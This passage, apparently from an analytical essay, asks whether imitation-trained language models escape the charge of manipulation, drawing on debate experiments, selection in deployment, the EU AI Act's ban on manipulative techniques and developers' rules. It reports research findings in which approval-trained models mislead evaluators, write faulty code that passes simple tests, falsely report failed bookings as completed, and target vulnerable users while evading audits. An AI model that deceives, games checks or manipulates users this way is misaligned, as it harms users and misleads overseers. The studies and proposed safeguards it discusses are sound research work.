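Training the models to detect fabricated claims did not solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues found that the models became almost perfect at detection but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Similarly, an officer whose job depends on the vote can learn exactly what makes a letter misleading and still send it.

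The same model played the juror, audited the strategies and supplied the penalty. The prosecutor could have learned to avoid only what that model labels as manipulation, which may explain some of the measured improvement. It would be useful to have human annotators check a sample of the penalised conversations.

### When an opponent can answer

In these experiments, no opponent challenged the persuaders' claims. At the simulated Old Bailey, no defence counsel could tell the juror that a claim did not appear in the evidence. El and Zou's messages competed for readers, but both advertised the same product or candidate, so the competition gave no incentive to expose exaggerations in the rival message.

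In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The models could read the story, but the judge who chose between their answers could not. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

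Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, partly through best-of-n sampling, which generates several arguments and keeps the one scored most likely to convince the judge. The selection used no information about which answer was correct, yet judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Both sides had the same help, so it must have benefited the right answer more than the wrong one.

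The council's letter shows why an opponent could have this effect. If residents read only the council's side, opening with the Mill Lane flood wins support. If opponents of the charge can print a reply on the same sheet, they will point out that the money would not replace the burst main, and residents may trust the rest of the letter less. A reward model trained on the responses of residents who had read both sides would score the flood opening lower, so the council could still select for effect and end up with a fairer letter.

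Later work supports the idea that the opponent matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. Debate training made judges more accurate, but training without an opponent did not, even though both rewarded convincing the judge.

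*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy by less than in earlier studies. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit from debate when people wrote the arguments.

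A story also contains an answer that both sides can quote, but whether a water charge is worth paying depends partly on what residents value. An opponent can more easily correct the council's account of Mill Lane than relieve the pressure residents feel when told what any decent neighbour would do. Residents would also have to read the reply, and many will stop after the first letter.

Even where debate works well, it answers only part of the manipulation objection. The debaters' arguments are still selected because they are likely to convince, so premise 1 holds for them as it does for the letter-picking system. They remain manipulative on Klenk's view, but on accounts based on what happens to the audience, they could be less manipulative than the arguments of an imitator that repeats campaigners' habits without an opponent. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore a problem for any defense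 of imitation based on the claim that selection for effect always misleads people more.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments set an imitator of human arguers beside the same imitator with selection and counted manipulation in both.

| Setting | Texts the model copied | Chosen for persuasive effect? | Audience | Closest measure to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political conversations in the UK | Language models' conversations with people | Yes | People | Inaccurate claims |
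| Political texts in the US | Arguments by people and by Claude models | Only in the last stage of training | People | None |
| Sales, elections and social media | The model's own messages | Yes | Simulated readers | Flags such as misrepresentation and populism |
| Old Bailey trials | Language models' clean prosecutions | No, for lacking unacceptable strategies | Simulated juror | 11 unacceptable strategies |

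The copied texts were written largely by language models, and copying them might produce arguments that rely more on statistics than campaigners' arguments do. In two of the experiments, the researchers had also chosen these texts for their effect on an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that copying had a small effect, which is reassuring about one round of such selection but doesn't replace a test of copying texts that weren't selected this way.

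Accuracy is also a poor guide to manipulation, as the Mill Lane letter shows. For example, a model that learned to replace doubtful statistics with shaming remarks would make fewer inaccurate claims but put more pressure on its readers. Manipulation could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same both when copying raised accuracy by 4.89 points and when selection lowered it by 2.22 points.

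In a direct test, researchers would fine-tune a base model on letters that people wrote about local charges, collected without regard to which campaigns won. One group of residents would get the model's first drafts, another would get the drafts that a reward model scored highest out of 12, and a third would get letters by human campaigners who had the same facts. Annotators who had read the engineer's report, but did not know where each letter came from, would mark false claims, misleading omissions and pressure. Researchers would ask residents factual questions about the charge before and after they read the letter, to find out whether it made their beliefs more or less accurate.

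Such a test would be practical. Suppose selection raised the share of manipulative letters from 2 to 5.5 per cent, as in the example where an officer could only sort persuasive drafts from unpersuasive ones. Researchers would need about 460 letters from each system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Reading both sets once would take about 800 hours at the pace of the professionals who annotated propaganda in news articles. Distinguishing the imitator from human campaigners could take many more letters, because the two may differ by much less.

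## Where selection enters in use, and which rules could limit it

Researchers running an experiment decide beforehand how a draft becomes a letter, but a council that buys an imitator rarely settles this permanently. There are five points where a letter's effect on people can start to determine what the council sends, and at some of them nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

| Where selection enters | Who selects | On what signal | Does anyone intend persuasion? |
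|---|---|---|---|
| An officer regenerates until a letter pleases her | The officer | Her own reaction | Sometimes |
| A firm tests variants on live audiences | The firm | Residents' payments, clicks or survey answers | Usually |
| A contractor retrains on logs of successful conversations | Whoever defines success | The outcome in the log | Not necessarily |
| A developer trains on user approval | The users | Thumbs up or down | Usually not |
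| Councils keep the vendor whose letters work | The councils, as buyers | Votes won or charges paid | The councils do, but the vendors need not |

An officer who keeps regenerating a letter is selecting by her own reaction, because no resident has seen a draft yet. She may want a letter that will win support, or only one that sounds like her. The fussier she is, the stronger the selection. If she accepts only one draft in fifty, a given kind of letter can be up to fifty times as common among the letters she accepts as among the drafts. A kind that makes up 2 per cent of drafts could therefore make up all the letters she accepts.

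Testing on live audiences replaces her guess with residents' behaviour, but it requires many residents. Suppose one letter wins over 40 per cent of households and another 44 per cent. A firm needs about 2,400 households per letter for a good chance of detecting the difference, so a town of 9,000 households could compare only three letters. A firm that writes for a hundred such towns could compare more than 300. The council may therefore buy a heavily selected letter without running any tests itself.

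A contractor may regard retraining on successful conversations as quality control. The effect depends on which conversations are logged as successes. If the software marks a conversation "resolved" when a resident stops objecting, a resident who felt shamed into silence is counted the same as one who got a good answer, and the next model is trained on both conversations.

Buyers can select for manipulation even when every vendor sells a pure imitator. Suppose half of the letters on the market come from vendors whose output is 2 per cent manipulative, and half from vendors at 10 per cent. As in earlier examples, manipulative letters persuade 60 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent. If each vendor's market share grows in proportion to its success, ten rounds of contracts raise the average rate of manipulation from 6 to about 8.5 per cent. The rise is slow, and the average can't pass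 10 per cent unless someone builds a more manipulative imitator. But an auditor who examined each vendor separately would miss the selection, because no vendor has optimized anything.

### What approval has taught models

The best evidence concerns training on approval. In one of the early experiments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a Llama base model to copy an earlier study's answers to questions about long texts and its arguments for those answers. This made the model close to the council's imitator. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicted whether people would judge an answer and its argument to be right. They wanted correct answers and did nothing to encourage misleading ones.

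The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, using a passage too long to read in that time. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, they accepted 41.0 per cent of the imitator's answers and 65.1 per cent of the trained model's. Training had barely improved the model's accuracy. Across all questions, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance.

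The trained model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it, and to make consistent arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect. Training with a more general reward model, based on the public's votes between chatbot answers, had a similar effect, with evaluators accepting 70.2 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent. In a programming task, the model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

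Evaluators given an hour instead of three minutes would surely have caught more. But few residents will spend even three minutes on a letter about a water charge, and they won't have the engineer's report beside them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies approval from users instead of evaluators. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained Llama assistant. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

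In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

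Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to exploit, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the population, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none that involved these users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

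These users were simulated, and real people's vulnerabilities may be harder to recognise than those in descriptions written to suggest gullibility. Williams and colleagues also call one of their settings unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly. The results show what a model can learn from approval when some people reward bad behaviour, but not how often people do this.

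A preliminary result from Williams and colleagues may matter more for the imitation proposal than their main ones. They found much the same behaviour with a variant of Expert Iteration, a method in which a model generally learns by imitating its own best outputs. That is close to retraining on logs of successful conversations, so a contractor who avoids reinforcement learning may still produce a model that behaves this way.

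Later evidence mostly fits these experiments. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is consistent with them, but Abdulhai and colleagues found assistant models more misleading than base models on some tasks and less misleading on others. Training on approval can apparently produce bad behavior or remove it, depending on what people approve of.

If a vendor trains the council's imitator on officers' ratings, the officers are in the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and will tend to get letters that look well researched to a busy officer. Residents' reactions play no direct part in this training, but if a letter's weak points are hard for the officer to spot, residents will probably miss them too.

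### Sending the first draft

The simplest rule would require the council to send the imitator's first draft. The officer could then not choose among drafts, whether or not she meant to choose for effect. But she also could not reject a letter that gave the wrong repair cost or looked like a court summons. A council could hardly defend sending residents a false figure on the grounds that its rules on manipulation forbade a second draft.

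A more sensible version of the rule would let the officer reject a draft only for a fault on a published list, such as a factual error, and require her to send the first draft without a listed fault. If she rejects one draft in ten on these grounds, any kind of letter becomes at most 1.11 times as likely to be sent, so a base rate of 2 per cent could rise to at most about 2.2 per cent. She would have to record each rejection, because an officer who wants a stronger letter could use a trivial fault as a pretext for rejecting a draft.

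She could also evade the rule by rewriting her instructions until the first draft was the one she wanted. The council would need to fix the instructions in advance or count every change to them as a new draft. A first-draft rule also doesn't limit selection that happened before the council bought the system.

### Whether selecting for accuracy moves the problem to the judge

Another rule would allow any number of drafts but let the council choose among them only for accuracy or the quality of their reasons. In principle, this fully answers the objection, even on Klenk's indifference view, because the council would choose letters for their reasons rather than their effect.

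In practice, anyone selecting for accuracy, including the council, can select only for what a judge believes is accurate. A letter can strengthen that belief by being right or by sounding right. Wen and colleagues' experiment is a warning because it used this kind of reward. The evaluators whose judgements trained the main reward model had no time limit and tried to pick the right answer, but optimizing for their verdicts still produced a model that was better at convincing people than at being correct.

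How much this matters depends on how well the judge can recognize accuracy. Suppose an official rates 12 drafts for accuracy, the council sends the highest-rated one, and the ratings follow a bell curve. If her ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with true accuracy, the chosen letter will on average be 1.3 standard deviations more accurate than a typical draft. If the rest of her rating comes from how assured a draft sounds, the letter will also sound about one standard deviation more assured. With a correlation of 0.2, the letter will be only 0.3 standard deviations more accurate but 1.6 more assured, so the same rule mostly selects for a confident tone.

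The judge is still in a better position than the residents. She knows that she is choosing among drafts, she can read the engineer's report, and she can spend an afternoon on it. So the rule moves part of the objection to the judge, who can do more about it. Her advantage shrinks if a program replaces her or if she wants the charge to pass.

Accuracy is also too narrow a standard, as the Mill Lane letter shows and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues about AI output in general. Besides checking accuracy, a judge would have to ask whether the letter omits anything that would change a reasonable reader's mind, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

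Judges could instead rate manipulation directly. Klenk describes fine-tuning a system on people's ratings of how manipulative its outputs are, and notes that this depends on how reliable the ratings are. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having language models filter problematic conversations out of the training data. The filters helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that they missed. A filter used once on finished drafts is safer than one used during training, because the model can't learn what gets past it.

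### Rules for retraining, buying and disclosure

A ban on using persuasion outcomes in retraining would address the selection that an officer never sees. The contractor could not use votes, payments or shifts in survey answers to decide which texts the next model copies. Listing the banned outcomes would be difficult. The list would have to include labels such as "resolved" and also approval ratings, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate from ratings alone.

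The drawback is that the contractor would also learn nothing about letters that confused people. The ban could exempt tests of understanding, such as asking residents who have read the letter what the charge will pay for. Selecting for correct answers still selects for an effect on readers, but that effect is a better grasp of the facts. Inspectors would need records of where each training text came from.

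None of this stops councils from keeping the vendor whose letters win. To prevent that, they would have to renew contracts on other grounds, such as an independent check of a sample of letters. They would be giving up votes for the sake of fairness, which a council in a close contest may not want to do.

Disclosure is the least demanding rule. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, includes a requirement to tell users when a system is meant to influence their decisions. Because this requirement depends on intention, it would not cover the officer who only wanted a letter she liked or the developer who only wanted satisfied users. A rule that required disclosing how the text was produced would be harder to avoid. The council could print at the foot of its letter, "A computer wrote 300 versions of this letter, and we sent the one we expected to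 win most support."

A sentence like that might remove the objection under the hidden influence account, but it changes little under the others, because residents who know that someone selected the letter still can't tell what the other 299 said. Krook adds a reason for caution, citing growing evidence that labels identifying AI can deepen users' trust in a system. That evidence is about AI labels in general, though, and a notice that admits to selection for effect might well reduce trust instead, which should be tested.

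| Rule | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the first draft | The officer's choice among drafts | Errors that a second draft would have fixed |
| Send the first draft without a listed fault | Nearly all of that choice | Checking and recording every rejection |
| Choose only for accuracy and completeness | Deliberate choice for effect on residents | Time from a judge who knows the facts |
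| Bar persuasion outcomes from retraining | Learning from what moved people | Feedback on letters that failed, unless tests of understanding are exempt |
| Disclose how the letter was chosen | Concealment of the selection | Little money, and possibly some support |

The council could reasonably combine several of these measures at modest expense: a short list of faults, a judge who has read the engineer's report, and a contract that keeps outcomes out of retraining. This package would reduce persuasive power somewhat, as happened to the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' experiments when they lost reward for unacceptable strategies.

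### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act already restricts some of this. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned practices that meet all four of its conditions.

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
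- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition matters most for imitation. It covers systems "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so intention is enough to meet it but isn't required. An authority could pursue the letter-picking system for its objective and the imitator for its effect. The manipulation objection depends on a message's origin, but under this condition the origin would change how the authority argued its case without by itself deciding the outcome.

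The ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intent, and *Beyond Accuracy* takes it to require proof of a manipulative purpose, but the Commission rejects that reading. The Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques, so the Commission describes them as techniques that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so.

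The guidelines give two examples of how this can happen. A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI for the first example. On the Commission's reading, the ban therefore covers an imitator that has learned manipulative techniques from campaigners, and its maker could not avoid the ban by arguing that the system only copied people.

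Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided the provider has taken suitable preventive measures wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't say how often a behaviour must occur before it stops being incidental. A vendor whose imitator writes one manipulative letter in fifty might claim the exception. A council that sends the best of 300 drafts would have a weaker claim, because selection could make manipulative letters much more common among those it sends.

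The guidelines also define manipulation more broadly than some accounts do. They cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, which would include the guilt trip that kept Janice from New York. They also refer to consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead through its presentation, as it does in the Mill Lane letter. But they exclude lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as it is transparent, relevant and accurate, and they don't treat advertising as manipulative in itself.

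The ban would still almost certainly not cover the council's letter. The guidelines require effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case, and a resident who votes for a modest water charge after reading a misleading letter has lost little money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold high and notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because it takes away people's control over their own behaviour, but the Act requires a further harm.

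Conversations could come closer to the threshold. For example, an imitator might cause real financial loss if it talked residents in debt out of claiming a discount. The Act covers cumulative harms in principle, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant exchanges with a chatbot.

The Act lets developers experiment with techniques that could count as manipulative before a system reaches the market, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. This exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A firm could therefore rely on it to try 300 letters on simulated residents, but not to post them to real households.

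Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined, so the vendor might be at greater risk of a fine than the council. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the Act's meaning.

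Legislators could have chosen more precise wording. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed definitions of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques that took account of incentives, intent and covertness, three of the axes Carroll and colleagues use. Including incentives would have helped distinguish an optimizer from an imitator.

### Developers' own rules

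Developers also set rules for their models and customers. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes the ban to customers as covering techniques "intended to" materially distort behaviour. The Act also refers to effects, so a customer who relied on that phrase alone would miss most of the ways an imitator could break the law.

The companies' instructions to their models define manipulation mainly by a message's effect on its reader. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, a test that resembles the hidden influence account. In 2025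 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI listed selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts among the ways a model might steer users towards an agenda of its own.

The Mill Lane letter emphasises selectively, but the agenda behind it is the council's. Anthropic likewise treats whether Claude should help a user write something persuasive as a question of avoiding harm, separate from Claude's own honesty. Both companies' instructions are addressed to the model, which doesn't control what happens to its drafts. It could follow them perfectly in all twelve drafts, and the officer could still send the one she expected to win the most votes.
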